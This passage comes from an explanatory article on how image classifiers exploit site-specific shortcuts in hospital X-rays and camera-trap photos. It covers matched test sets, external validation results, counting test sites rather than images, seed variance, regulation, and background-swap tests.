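Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital each film came from, and it was correct for 99.95% of NIH films, 99.98% of Mount Sinai films and 95.6% of Indiana films. Covering the metal tokens at the edge would not have hidden the hospital, because in a sample of 100 NIH films, an average of 36 of the 49 image regions were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty.

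Training on a single hospital does not remove the problem, because images can also differ between departments of the same hospital. On 6,254 portable X-rays from Mount Sinai held out for testing, a network identified without error whether each came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's films were stored with black and white reversed and carried distinctive text. The researchers noticed these differences only when they inspected the images manually, after the network had separated them.

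Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The odds were only 1.4 times as high, compared with a 43-fold difference between Mount Sinai and NIH, so recognizing the department would help a pneumonia detector much less than recognizing the hospital. The gain could be larger for a disease that doctors mostly treat in one unit.

### Matched test sets

In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) looked for shortcuts of this kind within Mount Sinai's health system. Of their 23,602 hip X-rays, 3% showed a fracture. Their image classifier detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. A model given no image, only hospital process variables such as the scanner, the department and the priority of the order, reached 0.89.

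To find out what the image classifier was using, the researchers kept it unchanged and altered the test set. They paired each of the 207 test films with a fracture with the film without one that was most similar on the recorded variables, using each film only once. After this matching, a scanner or department that used to suggest a fracture is about as common among the negatives as among the positives, so a classifier that only recognizes the scanner can no longer tell the two groups apart.

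| How the team chose the films without a fracture | AUC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also matched on body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also matched on hospital process variables | 0.52 |

The last score is indistinguishable from guessing, with a 95% interval of 0.46 to 0.58. Matching on age and sex, the usual precaution, revealed almost nothing. We cannot fully separate the effects of patients and hospital processes from the table, because the two overlap. For example, matching on symptoms also evened out the fracture rates on the two busiest scanners.

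The classifier was weak, so its failure is limited evidence about other models. It reduced each X-ray to ten numbers that summarized the largest differences between films, and the scanner model was the best predictor of eight of those numbers. A fracture can be a thin line, and the ten numbers may not have captured it.

A better hip-fracture model passed the same kind of test, with an AUC of 0.99 on both the random and the fully matched test sets. Gale and colleagues had trained it on emergency patients in Adelaide, Australia. The model first located the hip joint and then examined that region at high resolution, which removed most of the image's edges. It also had about twice as many training films, a higher fracture rate and more careful labels. However, the Adelaide records contained fewer variables, so the matching was less demanding.

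Matched test sets don't require a second hospital, only good records of how each image came about. They can miss a shortcut that depends on something nobody recorded. They can also wrongly suggest a shortcut if the matched patients without the disease are harder to distinguish from the sick ones than unmatched patients would be. For example, someone who has fallen and is in pain may have another injury that looks like a fracture. A moderate drop in performance therefore needs further investigation, while a drop to 0.5 is hard to explain by difficult cases alone.

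A model can pass the test and still be unsafe. MobiHealthNews reported that a hip-fracture model trained at the Royal Adelaide Hospital outperformed radiologists but made mistakes in further testing that would prevent its safe use.

A harsher test reverses the association instead of removing it. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) trained networks on data in which a second feature, such as the patient's sex, was correlated with the diagnosis, then tested them on data in which the correlation was reversed. Relying on the second feature then leads to wrong answers. How much the networks relied on it depended on how strong the correlation was in training, as in the pneumonia experiment.

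### Chest X-ray models that held up elsewhere

*CheXpedition* (Rajpurkar, Chen and colleagues, 2020) took the top ten models from a public competition on Stanford's CheXpert data and tested them on 420 X-rays from the NIH without further training. The models' average AUC over five findings was 0.897. At the radiologists' false-alarm rate, the models caught more cases than the radiologists did for four findings and slightly fewer for the fifth, consolidation (44.3% against 45.6%).

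*CheXternal*, a follow-up by Rajpurkar, Joshi and colleagues (2021), compared eight competition models with radiologists on films from Stanford and NIH. It used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers. The models averaged 0.570 at Stanford and 0.578 at NIH, while the radiologists scored 0.568 at Stanford and 0.537 at NIH. On the NIH films, five models did significantly better than the radiologists and none did significantly worse.

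The radiologists' scores help show whether the models did worse at a new hospital because they failed to generalize or because the test was harder. On enlarged hearts, the models' score fell from 0.643 at Stanford to 0.517 at NIH, while the radiologists' fell from 0.566 to 0.492. Since the radiologists also did worse, the NIH cases were probably harder or their labels less consistent. That may not fully explain the models' drop, which was larger.

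*CheXternal* suggests that its results differ from those of Zech and colleagues because newer public datasets are larger and better. *CheXpedition* also cites heatmaps suggesting that the model used clinically relevant parts of the image. Neither study tested its explanation by varying the training data.

A simpler reason to expect a difference is that CheXpert comes from one hospital, so a network trained on it has no differences between hospitals to exploit. The largest drop in the pneumonia study came from a network trained on data from two hospitals. The tasks also differed, since none of the five competition findings was pneumonia, and some of them, such as fluid around the lungs or an enlarged heart, take up a large part of the image. The 420 films were also a selected sample with at least 50 cases of each finding, not a typical run of patients.

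### Training on marked lesions

More data did not reliably help when Luo, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested it directly in *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis*. They started with 34,501 chest X-rays on which radiologists had marked nine conditions with boxes. They trained one network, CheXNet, on yes-or-no labels for the whole image and another, CheXDet, on the boxes. In a third run, they gave CheXNet another 179,919 X-rays from CheXpert.

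The first two networks performed about equally well on the internal test when trained on the full original training set, but their performance differed on PadChest, a dataset from Spain.

| Finding on PadChest | CheXNet | CheXNet with CheXpert added | CheXDet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Nodule | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Mass | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Pneumonia | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
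| Enlarged heart | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

CheXNet's AUC for fractures fell from 0.93 on the internal test to 0.55 on PadChest, which is close to chance. CheXDet had an AUC of 0.74 on PadChest even when it was trained on only a fifth of the images. The boxes helped most with small lesions that can appear anywhere and made no clear difference for large findings in predictable places.

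The obvious interpretation is that the boxes forced the network to rely on the lesion instead of a feature that accompanied it. But CheXDet also used a different architecture and larger images (768 pixels across instead of 512), both of which could help with small fractures. Luo and colleagues note that CheXDet still did worse on external data than on internal data, and they suspect that it also learned shortcuts, though fewer of them.

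### External results in 2025 and 2026

For common chest X-ray findings, the gap in AUC between hospitals can now be small. *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification* trained networks on MIMIC-CXR, some starting from the DINOv3 foundation model, and tested them on the NIH and CheXpert collections. The AUC was 0.009 to 0.027 lower than in the corresponding internal tests. A network with ordinary ImageNet pretraining had one of the smallest gaps, so foundation models were not the only reason the gaps were small.

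A small loss in AUC can come with many more false alarms. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* found that F1 fell much more than AUC when models moved between public datasets. The models typically still detected the sick patients but flagged many more healthy ones. An upward shift in scores across a whole hospital would have this effect.

Losses are larger in other tasks. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, every model did worse on mammograms from outside sites, and AUC fell by 0.12 on average. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* cites a systematic review in which most models did worse on external data and almost a quarter lost more than 0.10.

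*Jolia* (2026) compared about ten foundation models for CT scans on public collections and on separate external ones. All scored lower on the external scans, by 1 to 9 points out of 100 for the abdomen and 7 to 18 for the chest. Differences in patients or labels may explain part of the drop. The model that scored highest on the public chest scans also scored highest on the external ones.

Several recent evaluations retrain part of the model at the new hospital, but a good result after retraining does not show that the original model would have worked there. *DALE-CT* (2026) found that its chest CT models struggled when applied directly to another hospital's scans, so it kept the features and trained a new classifier there. In *nnFoundation* (2026), outside partners fine-tuned the models on their own data, and the results varied more than on the internal benchmark. Local training can be a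 good solution, and *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026) reports that it closed much of the gap for chest X-rays in Thailand. But it requires local labels, and the model may learn the new hospital's shortcuts.

*With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination* (2026) trained on gastric pathology slides from four hospitals and tested on a fifth, rotating through all five, and reached an average AUC of about 0.84. The method subtracts each hospital's average features, which it can estimate from ten unlabeled slides. Replacing the test hospital's average with that of the training hospitals, without retraining, lowered AUC by only 0.002. AUC can miss a shift common to all of a hospital's slides, so this small drop does not show that hospital differences are harmless.

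It is also getting harder to find a hospital whose images were not used to train a foundation model. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) notes that the MedGemma models were trained on MIMIC-CXR, and RAD-DINO on 368,960 images from MIMIC-CXR and 223,648 from CheXpert. Prior exposure to images does not always raise a model's score on them. In one set of questions, a classifier built on RAD-DINO was right on 96.4% of previously seen images and 93.5% of unseen ones. In another, its balanced accuracy was higher on unseen images, at 66.9% compared with 61.9% on seen ones.

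*Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) found the same problem in tuberculosis screening, where one foundation model had already used the dataset meant for its external test. A conventional network trained for the study was almost perfect on held-out images from its own source but much worse on two outside collections. Large gaps remained after it was retrained without suspected duplicates.

Models sometimes score higher on external data than on the internal test set, as they did on NIH films in the *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026). The organizers had screened the NIH cases and radiologists had confirmed them, so the films may have been clearer examples with more accurate labels. Zech and colleagues had warned in 2018 that a carefully selected external set could have this effect. A difference in difficulty between the test sets can hide a shortcut or suggest one that isn't there.

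Most diagnostic models are never tested at an outside hospital. Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, could confirm independent external validation for only 173 of 705 studies (24.5%). Only ten studies reported on calibration or uncertainty, which would help reveal a hospital-wide shift in the scores. For brain-tumor MRI, *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* puts the share with external validation at 18.8%.

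Even when researchers test a model at several hospitals, a good average can hide a local failure. In 2025, *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI* tested tumor-outlining programs on data from 32 institutions and found that they performed well on average but had distinct failures in the worst cases. In August 2026, a study of RBfracture, a commercial fracture detector, covered 1,500 consecutive patients at hospitals in Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands. Overall sensitivity, the share of fractures it caught, was a steady 80% to 86%, according to AuntMinnie's *AI fracture detection device validated across three European hospitals*. But for wrists and hands, sensitivity was 75% at one hospital and 91% to 94% at the others.

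## How far a held-out-site result predicts the next site

A held-out-site test usually gives a model's average performance over whichever sites the researchers could get. A hospital or survey team elsewhere needs to know how the model will do at its own site. A forecast for that one site is much less certain than the average, and more images from the same test sites barely improve it.

### Counting sites instead of images

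Images from one site share a scanner or a view, a set of patients or animals, and often a labeler, so they tend to be easy or hard together. The effective sample size for predicting performance at a new site is therefore closer to the number of sites than to the number of images.

Here is an invented example. A model's accuracy varies between sites with a standard deviation of 10 points, and researchers measure an average of 75% at nine sites drawn at random. The standard error of that average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of sites:

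10 / √9 ≈ 3.3 points

A forecast for the next single site has two sources of error. The measured average may be off, and the new site will differ from the average. Adding the two variances gives:

√(10² + 10²/9) ≈ 10.5 points

If site accuracies follow a bell curve, the 95% range is about 68% to 82% for the true average but 54% to 96% for the next site. Both ranges hold only if the researchers know the standard deviation. If they estimate it from the same nine sites, the range for the next site widens to about 51% to 99%.

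Adding more images per site barely reduces the standard error of the average across sites. It is 3.6 points with 100 images per site, 3.4 with 1,000, and 3.3 with unlimited images. Someone who treated 9,000 images from nine sites as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.5 points, about a seventh of the correct value. Those 9,000 images estimate the average roughly as precisely as 166 images from 166 different sites.

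An average also says little about rare failures. In a second invented example, one site in ten breaks the model completely, perhaps because it has an unusual scanner. The chance that nine independently drawn sites include none of these is:

0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39

If a model fails at 10% of sites, a test at nine sites misses the problem 39% of the time. Getting that chance below 5% takes 29 sites. If a model passes at all nine sites, its failure rate could still be as high as 28%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If it passes at a single hospital, the rate could be as high as 95%.

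Both examples assume randomly drawn sites, but researchers usually test at sites that already have labeled images and willing staff. Hospitals in one network may buy the same scanners, and neighboring cameras may photograph the same forest, so we can learn less from nine such sites than from nine independent ones.

To account for the grouping, Fergus resampled whole camera sites instead of single images when he calculated confidence intervals for his African test. The 95% interval for DeepFaune-SSA's accuracy was 0.894 to 0.908, twice as wide as it would have been if he had treated the images as independent. SpeciesNet scored 0.530 under a rule that gave no credit for broad labels. Its interval of 0.503 to 0.557 was more than four times as wide as the image-based one, so its errors must have been concentrated at particular sites.

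These intervals still cover an average rather than the result at the next camera. The Namibian dataset has no site identifiers, so Fergus resampled image sequences instead of sites, which makes the interval too narrow if sequences from the same camera resemble each other. A forecast for another country would rest on a sample of three countries.

### Choosing the model on the test site

A held-out-site test can be invalid regardless of how its interval is calculated. The simplest mistake is to split the data by image, which puts the same sites in the training and test sets. In the Borneo survey, withholding whole cameras instead of bursts of images cut the score by more than half.

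A subtler mistake is to hold out a site properly and then use it to decide which model to report. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz measured the effect of this mistake (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020). Their test collection, DomainBed, includes four of the camera locations from the 2018 wildlife dataset. They held out each location in turn and trained 20 networks on the other three, each with a random combination of training settings such as the learning rate. They then used three different rules to choose one of the 20 networks.

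| Rule for choosing the network | Accuracy at the held-out camera |
|---|---|
| Best on new images from the training cameras | 47.2% |
| Best average when each training camera is left out in turn | 46.2% |
| Best on a sample of images from the held-out camera | 52.7% |

Choosing on the held-out camera added 5.5 points, even though the final score used different images. The gain came from knowing the location, so it may not carry over to the next camera. It is also larger than the differences between training methods. Under the first rule, standard training and eight alternatives designed to generalize better all scored between 46.1% and 49.3%. A researcher who chose on the test camera for a new method and on the training cameras for the others could easily report an improvement that the method did not produce.

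The effect was even larger on a set of artificially colored digits, in which the relationship between color and label changes from one domain to the next. One of the eight alternatives, invariant risk minimization, is designed to find features that relate to the label in the same way everywhere. It scored 51.8% when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings on the training domains and 70.2% when they chose them on the test domain. In practice, nobody would have known to use the settings that produced the higher score, so that score alone could wrongly suggest that the method had largely overcome the color shortcut.

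The remedy is to choose the model on a third group of sites, separate from the training and test sites. The camera-trap benchmark in *WILDS* reserves 32 cameras for this and keeps each burst of pictures together. A developer with only three or four sites has too few to set a group aside. Leaving out one of three training cameras, as in DomainBed's second rule, means choosing settings for networks trained on only two cameras.

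### Identical training, different results

A random seed determines a network's starting weights and the order of its training images. Changing the seed usually has little effect on internal test results, but it can greatly change results at a new hospital.

Camelyon17-WILDS, the hospital benchmark in *WILDS*, tests whether a network can detect tumor in image patches from a hospital it was not trained on. The patches are 96 pixels square and cut from microscope slides of lymph nodes from people with breast cancer. Three hospitals supply the training images, a fourth supplies images for tuning, and a fifth supplies the test images. Hospitals stain and scan their slides differently, which changes the colors. The training and test sets each contain equal numbers of tumor and normal patches, so a difference in how common tumors are cannot explain a drop in performance between them.

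The benchmark's creators trained the same network ten times with different seeds. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in parentheses.

| Images used for tuning | New patches from the training hospitals | Patches from the test hospital |
|---|---|---|
| From the training hospitals | 98.7% (0.1) | 65.8% (4.9) |
| From a fourth hospital | 93.2% (5.2) | 70.3% (6.4) |

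In the first row, the ten networks scored almost the same on the internal test, but their scores at the new hospital typically differed by several points. A developer could not have used any internal test to choose among them. Tuning on a fourth hospital raised the average at the fifth by 4.5 points, but each average comes from only ten variable runs, so the gain could be partly luck.

A paper that reported a single run from the second row could have given almost any figure between 58% and 83%, which makes it hard to compare methods. *WILDS* also tested three training methods meant to reduce dependence on the hospital, and all had lower averages than standard training. But if the scores follow a bell curve, a researcher who ran each method once would have seen Group DRO, one of the three, beat standard training about 42% of the time. CORAL, another of the three, would have beaten it 14% of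 the time despite averaging almost 11 points less.

The standard error of the 70.3% accuracy, calculated from the test hospital's 85,054 patches, is less than 0.2 points. But those patches come from just ten slides at one hospital, which the benchmark's creators picked because its images looked the most distinctive. The result therefore shows that accuracy can drop severely at a new hospital, though it is a poor estimate of the drop at a typical one.

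Selecting the best of several networks can also add to the effect of chance. Suppose a developer trains 20 equally good networks whose accuracies at the test hospital vary with a standard deviation of 4.9 points, as in the first row, and reports the best. That network will score about nine points above the average of the 20. It may be the best one for that hospital, but there is no reason to expect the same advantage at the next hospital.

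*Accuracy on the Line* compared many kinds of network on the same benchmark. Networks that scored 95% on the internal test scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. The range stayed wide even after the researchers averaged ten runs of each network, so the choice of network and training settings matters as well as the seed. Starting from a network already trained on everyday photographs did not make the internal score a better guide. Strongly altering the training images (data augmentation) reduced the variation but did not remove it.

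D'Amour, Heller and colleagues called the general problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). Many different rules can fit the training data and pass the internal test equally well, so small accidents of training determine which one a network learns. In one of their examples, networks for detecting diabetic eye disease that differed only in their random seed performed similarly on familiar types of camera, but their results varied more on a type missing from training.

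On the camera-trap benchmark, macro-F1 at new cameras varied much less between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.013. One likely reason is that the score averages over 48 test cameras, so a poor result at one can be offset by a good result at another. With 243 training cameras, there may also be fewer location-bound rules that fit all the data.

### When internal and external accuracy rise together

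Despite the exceptions, internal accuracy is often a good guide to which model will do best elsewhere. *Accuracy on the Line* evaluated more than 3,000 models on various datasets and usually found that models with higher internal accuracy also had higher external accuracy. When the two accuracies were plotted against each other after a standard rescaling, the models fell close to a straight line. For new camera traps, the line explained 88% of the variation among networks pretrained on everyday photographs and 54% among those trained from scratch.

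Many researchers took this pattern as a sign that shortcuts rarely do harm in practice, because a model that owed its higher accuracy to shortcuts should do worse at new sites. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argued instead, in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, that such benchmarks are poor tests of shortcut reliance, because the new sites do not change the shortcut enough to hurt the models that use it.

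Among models that recognize animals equally well, those that rely more on the background are more accurate at the training cameras. If the new cameras have the same link between background and species, these models are also more accurate there, and their higher external scores reflect a shared shortcut. If the link is missing at the new cameras, relying on the background gains nothing, and if it is reversed, the models that scored highest at the training cameras score lowest at the new ones. The pneumonia experiment by Zech and colleagues had this last pattern, in which the network with the highest internal score had the lowest Indiana score.

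Salaudeen and colleagues derived conditions under which a change of site reveals reliance on a shortcut. They found that under these conditions, accuracy at the original sites should not have a strong positive correlation with accuracy at the new site. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), they then found this correlation in many of the DomainBed and *WILDS* datasets they checked. The later conference version of *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* recommends looking for events that break a shortcut naturally, such as a pandemic.

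The correlation also depends on which models the researchers compare. If some models are much better than others at recognizing animals, they will be more accurate at both sites, and this can hide a smaller loss from relying on the background. A positive correlation is therefore weak evidence that a model is free of shortcuts, and it does not prove that the shortcut still worked at the test site.

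Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also found such hidden losses in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. They trained thousands of networks on pictures from three of the 2018 camera locations and tested them on a fourth. Across networks, the correlation between internal and external accuracy was 0.89. They then searched the fourth location's pictures for a subset on which networks with higher internal accuracy had lower external accuracy, and found one of about 1,000 pictures, 16% of the total, where the correlation was −0.77.

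They did the same for chest X-rays, with four public collections for training and MIMIC-CXR for testing. The correlation was 0.86 over all the test films and −0.60 on a subset that contained 77% of them. Both can be true because a correlation measures how consistently two scores move together, not how far they move. If a better network loses one point on 77% of the films and gains 20 on the rest, its overall accuracy still rises by almost four points.

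Searching thousands of images for a negative correlation could produce one by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose the subsets with one group of networks and checked them with another. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and subsets of the most frequently misclassified images had a weak one, so difficulty alone does not explain the negative correlation.

It is less clear that shortcuts are the cause. In the wildlife subset, the bobcats were often partly hidden or photographed in infrared, while the excluded pictures resembled the training data, with centered bobcats in daylight. That suggests the networks relied on lighting or pose at least as much as on scenery. For X-rays, a consistent difference in labeling could have the same effect, because a network that learned one hospital's labeling rule more exactly would disagree more often with another hospital's labels.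 The method finds groups of images worth examining, but someone still has to work out what the images in each group have in common.

### Differences between 546 cameras

StreamTrap, the benchmark by Jeon and colleagues, covers far more sites than most tests. It contains pictures from 546 cameras in 17 public datasets, each with more than 1,000 usable images over at least six months. The team tested BioCLIP 2, a foundation model that can recognize more than 800,000 species, without further training. They cropped the pictures around the animals, leaving some background, and gave the model a list of the species expected at each camera. They scored it by balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy across species so that common ones do not dominate.

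BioCLIP 2 exceeded 90% at 161 cameras and scored between 50% and 80% at another 162. If nearly all the remaining cameras fell between 80% and 90%, a bell curve fitted to these counts has an average of about 85% and a standard deviation of about nine points. The 10 points in the invented example are therefore realistic. Someone who installs a new camera cannot tell from the 85% average whether the model will be excellent there or barely usable.

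The team tried to use the model's average confidence on unlabeled pictures to predict its accuracy on a new camera. The two were moderately correlated, but many cameras did not fit the pattern. For now, the only reliable way to find out the accuracy is to label some pictures from the new camera.

Training on those labels can lower a model's accuracy. Jeon and colleagues divided each camera's pictures into periods of about 30 days, trained the model on everything up to the end of one period and tested it on the next. They first tried ordinary fine-tuning, which updates the whole network, at 20 cameras chosen to cover a wide range of initial accuracies.

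| Model | Average over 20 cameras |
|---|---|
| BioCLIP 2 without further training | 75.8% |
| After ordinary fine-tuning on the camera's past | 53.2% |
| After fine-tuning with the improved method | 82.2% |
| Improved method, trained on images from all periods | 90.4% |

Ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy at all 20 cameras, from 66.0% to 11.4% at one of them. The improved method changes only a small number of added weights and compensates for rare species during training. It raised accuracy at 15 cameras and lowered it at the other five. The last row is not a realistic option because it uses training images from the future.

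An internal test that mixes pictures from every month would have hidden part of this problem. Later pictures from the same site differ from earlier ones in most of the important ways that pictures from a new site would, because leaves fall, snow covers the ground and some animals migrate.

At eight cameras with more than a year of pictures, the researchers stopped updating the model partway through and tested it on all the later pictures. After training on the first quarter of the periods, it scored 73.1%, below the 76.2% it had scored with no training. It scored 77.8% after half the periods and 82.7% after three quarters. Some of this improvement may come from the test months, which differ for each stopping point.

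### Why variation does not prove background reliance

Accuracy differs widely between cameras and changes over time, but these results alone don't show that BioCLIP 2 relies on backgrounds, because lighting, distance and the species mix also vary between cameras, as in the earlier wildlife experiments. Here the species lists also differ in length, and choosing between two species is easier than choosing between ten.

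The failure of fine-tuning can also be explained without a shortcut. On average, the two most common species supplied about 71% of a camera's pictures, or around 4,500 images, while the two rarest supplied about 49 images. Ordinary training on such data favors the common species, which sharply lowers balanced accuracy. Change over time is only part of the problem. When Jeon and colleagues removed the time gap by training on images from all periods, ordinary fine-tuning still did worse than no training at 214 of the 546 cameras.

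Background reliance could still contribute. A network trained on past images from a single camera could learn that deer appear when the grass is green. To test this, researchers would have to change the grass in the images while keeping the deer the same.

*WILDS* describes a way to rule out another explanation, that the new sites are harder. Researchers train a second model on a mixture that includes images from the new sites, then test both models on the same test images from those sites. In its wheat-counting benchmark, which tests on countries that are absent from training, the model trained on the mixture scored 63.3% and the ordinary model 49.6%, so the new fields were not too difficult to learn. This method needs many labeled images from the test sites, and *WILDS* did not use it for its camera-trap benchmark. It also can't show whether the ordinary model did worse because it relied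 on backgrounds or because its training data had too few examples of the local crops or animals.

### Testing at every hospital

If results vary this much, a hospital might do better to test the model on its own patients than to trust an average from elsewhere. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) proposed in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* that each hospital test a model before using it and regularly afterward. Repeating the test matters because scanners, patients and treatment practices change, just as the view from a camera does.

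A local test directly measures how well the model works at the hospital that plans to use it. The hospital no longer has to predict its own result from other sites, so the 10.5-point error in the invented example disappears. The error from the local sample remains, and it can be large for rare conditions. If a model catches 80% of pneumonia cases, an estimate based on 39 cases, the number in the Indiana test, has a standard error of 6.4 points. Small hospitals may need years to collect enough cases for a precise estimate.

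Local testing also can't entirely replace external validation. Someone has to decide whether a model is good enough to offer to hospitals, and it would be wasteful for hundreds of them to discover the same failure separately. Testing at several outside hospitals can reveal a location-bound shortcut before any patient depends on the model.

If a developer has retrained the model on the hospital's own images, a local test becomes an internal test. A model that relies on a shortcut tied to that hospital's scanner or portable films will pass it. The shortcut may do little harm while the hospital's imaging stays the same, but the model could fail suddenly when the scanner is replaced. A hospital that relies on local tests should repeat them after every such change, not just on a fixed schedule. External validation at many hospitals and local testing at each one measure different things, and the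 case for doing both is stronger than for replacing one with the other.

### What regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already treats the site as a possible source of error. In 2021 the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices. The regulators call for monitoring after release and for independent training and test sets, and they ask developers to look for links between the two sets, including shared patients, data acquisition methods and sites. In draft guidance on AI-enabled device software issued in January 2025, the FDA asks manufacturers to show that their test data represent the intended patients and conditions of use, though FDA guidance is not legally binding.

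The FDA also lets a manufacturer get advance approval for specified changes to a model, under a predetermined change control plan. These changes can differ between hospitals, which makes local retraining easier. But each locally changed model is then a separate model, so good results at one hospital are weaker evidence about the version at another.

The European Union's AI Act requires training and test data for systems it classifies as high-risk to reflect the geographical and practical setting in which people will use them, as far as the system's purpose requires. Providers must also monitor performance after sale. Most of these duties do not apply yet because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk requirements to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*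 (2026).

The Act does not set a minimum number of test sites. A developer who tests at three independently drawn hospitals has a 73% chance of missing a failure that affects one hospital in ten.

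## Changing the background or scanner while the subject stays the same

Held-out-site tests change too many things at once to show what caused a lower score. A more direct test keeps the subject and changes only its surroundings. Replacing the hillside behind a coyote, for example, doesn't change the correct answer. If the classifier's output changes anyway, the classifier was relying on the hillside, since relying on a feature means that changing that feature alone changes the output.

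### Moving an animal to another camera

Researchers call the new scene a counterfactual background. For a classifier trained on several camera traps, the test has five steps:

1. Collect pictures of animals from the training cameras, and empty frames from the same cameras. False triggers supply plenty of empty frames.
2. Trace each animal's outline and cut the animal out.
3. Paste it into an empty frame from a camera where its species is common, then into one from a camera where its species is rare, keeping its size and position the same.
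4. Run the unchanged classifier on both composites and record the labels and scores.
5. Compare the two results for each animal, then average over many animals.

The backgrounds should come from other training cameras, because the model may have learned to associate them with the wrong label for the animal. A background from an unfamiliar camera only removes the cue that the shortcut relies on.

If the classifier adds a site term to the evidence from the subject, as in the log-odds formula for pneumonia, this comparison isolates the site term. The subject contributes the same amount to both scores, so it cancels when the tester subtracts one from the other:

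log-odds(y | x, site A) − log-odds(y | x, site B) = log-odds(y | site A) − log-odds(y | site B)

A network that had fully learned the difference in pneumonia rates between Mount Sinai and NIH would change its predicted odds of pneumonia 43-fold if the same lungs could appear in an X-ray from the other hospital.

The label can stay the same even when the score moves that far. Suppose a film shows signs that are 10,000 times as likely with pneumonia as without it. The probability of pneumonia would be 99.98% at Mount Sinai and 99.2% at NIH, so both films would count as positive at almost any threshold. A tester who records only labels will miss the shortcut in easy cases like this one.

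### The background gap

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, measured the effect of changing the background with a single number, the background gap. They took everyday photographs from ImageNet, a large labeled collection, and grouped them into nine classes such as dog, fish and vehicle. They then cut out each subject and built two test sets, one with every subject on a background from its own class and the other with every subject on a background from a randomly chosen class. The background gap is a model's accuracy on the first set minus its accuracy on the second.

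Both sets consist of pasted images because pasting itself causes errors. It leaves hard edges and odd lighting, and sometimes cuts off a leg. If these problems are equally common in both sets, they cancel in the subtraction.

Suppose camera A overlooks a water hole and mostly photographs deer, while camera B sits on a ridge and mostly photographs coyotes. A tester cuts 100 deer and 100 coyotes out of the photos and runs the classifier on four versions of each.

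| Version | Correct out of 200 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 190 | 95% |
| Pasted into the species' usual camera | 176 | 88% |
| Pasted into the other camera | 120 | 60% |
| Pasted into a camera chosen by coin toss | 148 | 74% |

The background gap is 88 − 74 = 14 points. Comparing the original photographs with the coin-toss set would give 21 points, but seven of those come from pasting. The full effect of switching cameras is 88 − 60 = 28 points, twice the gap, because half of the coin tosses pick the usual camera. With *k* equally likely backgrounds, the gap is (1 − 1/*k*) times the full effect. This fraction is half with two cameras and eight-ninths with nine classes, so gaps from tests with different numbers of backgrounds need correcting before comparison.

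Xiao and colleagues' results for two copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, show how much the pasted control matters. One copy was trained on all of ImageNet and the other only on images of the nine classes.

| Training images | Original | Same-class background | Random background | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 |
| The nine classes only | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 |

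The two networks scored almost the same on original images and on random backgrounds, with each losing about 20 points between the two. But a matching background helped the second network more than twice as much as the first, while the first lost more accuracy from pasting. Comparing only the original and random-background scores would therefore wrongly suggest that the networks relied on the background equally.

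Across the ten networks that Xiao and colleagues tested, the gap ranged from 6 to 22 points. They estimate that standard networks need the background to classify about 35% of the test images correctly. That figure covers images that a network classified correctly in the original but incorrectly on a random background, so it includes errors caused by pasting the subject onto a new background.

The effect on a single image can be much larger than the average gap. The researchers searched for the most misleading background for each subject, and for 87.5% of subjects they found one that made the network name the background's class. Few users will encounter a background chosen to fool the classifier, but a camera trap has the same background in every picture, so an unlucky view could cause the same mistake for months.

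ImageNet's photographs come from many places, so its gap mostly reflects shortcuts that work almost anywhere, such as using water in the background to identify a fish. Measuring reliance on particular locations would require empty frames from particular cameras.

### Training on pasted animals

Camera-trap researchers have used composites to train new classifiers. Mesnage and colleagues worked with Snapshot Serengeti, a collection of images from 225 camera locations in Tanzania. They used a program to cut out animals, then checked the 5,235 cutouts by hand and kept 3,585. In each of ten runs, they set aside a random fifth of the locations for testing and trained two networks on the rest. One network was trained on 500 real pictures per species, and the other on the same pictures plus 500 composites per species.

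The composites raised mean average precision, a score for finding and naming animals, by 0.0156 at the withheld locations. This is a relative gain of about 8%, so the starting score must have been only about 0.2. Most species improved, but eight did substantially worse, including elephants and hippopotamuses. In a separate experiment with very few real pictures, composites helped when each species had one or two real pictures and appeared to hurt when each had four or eight.

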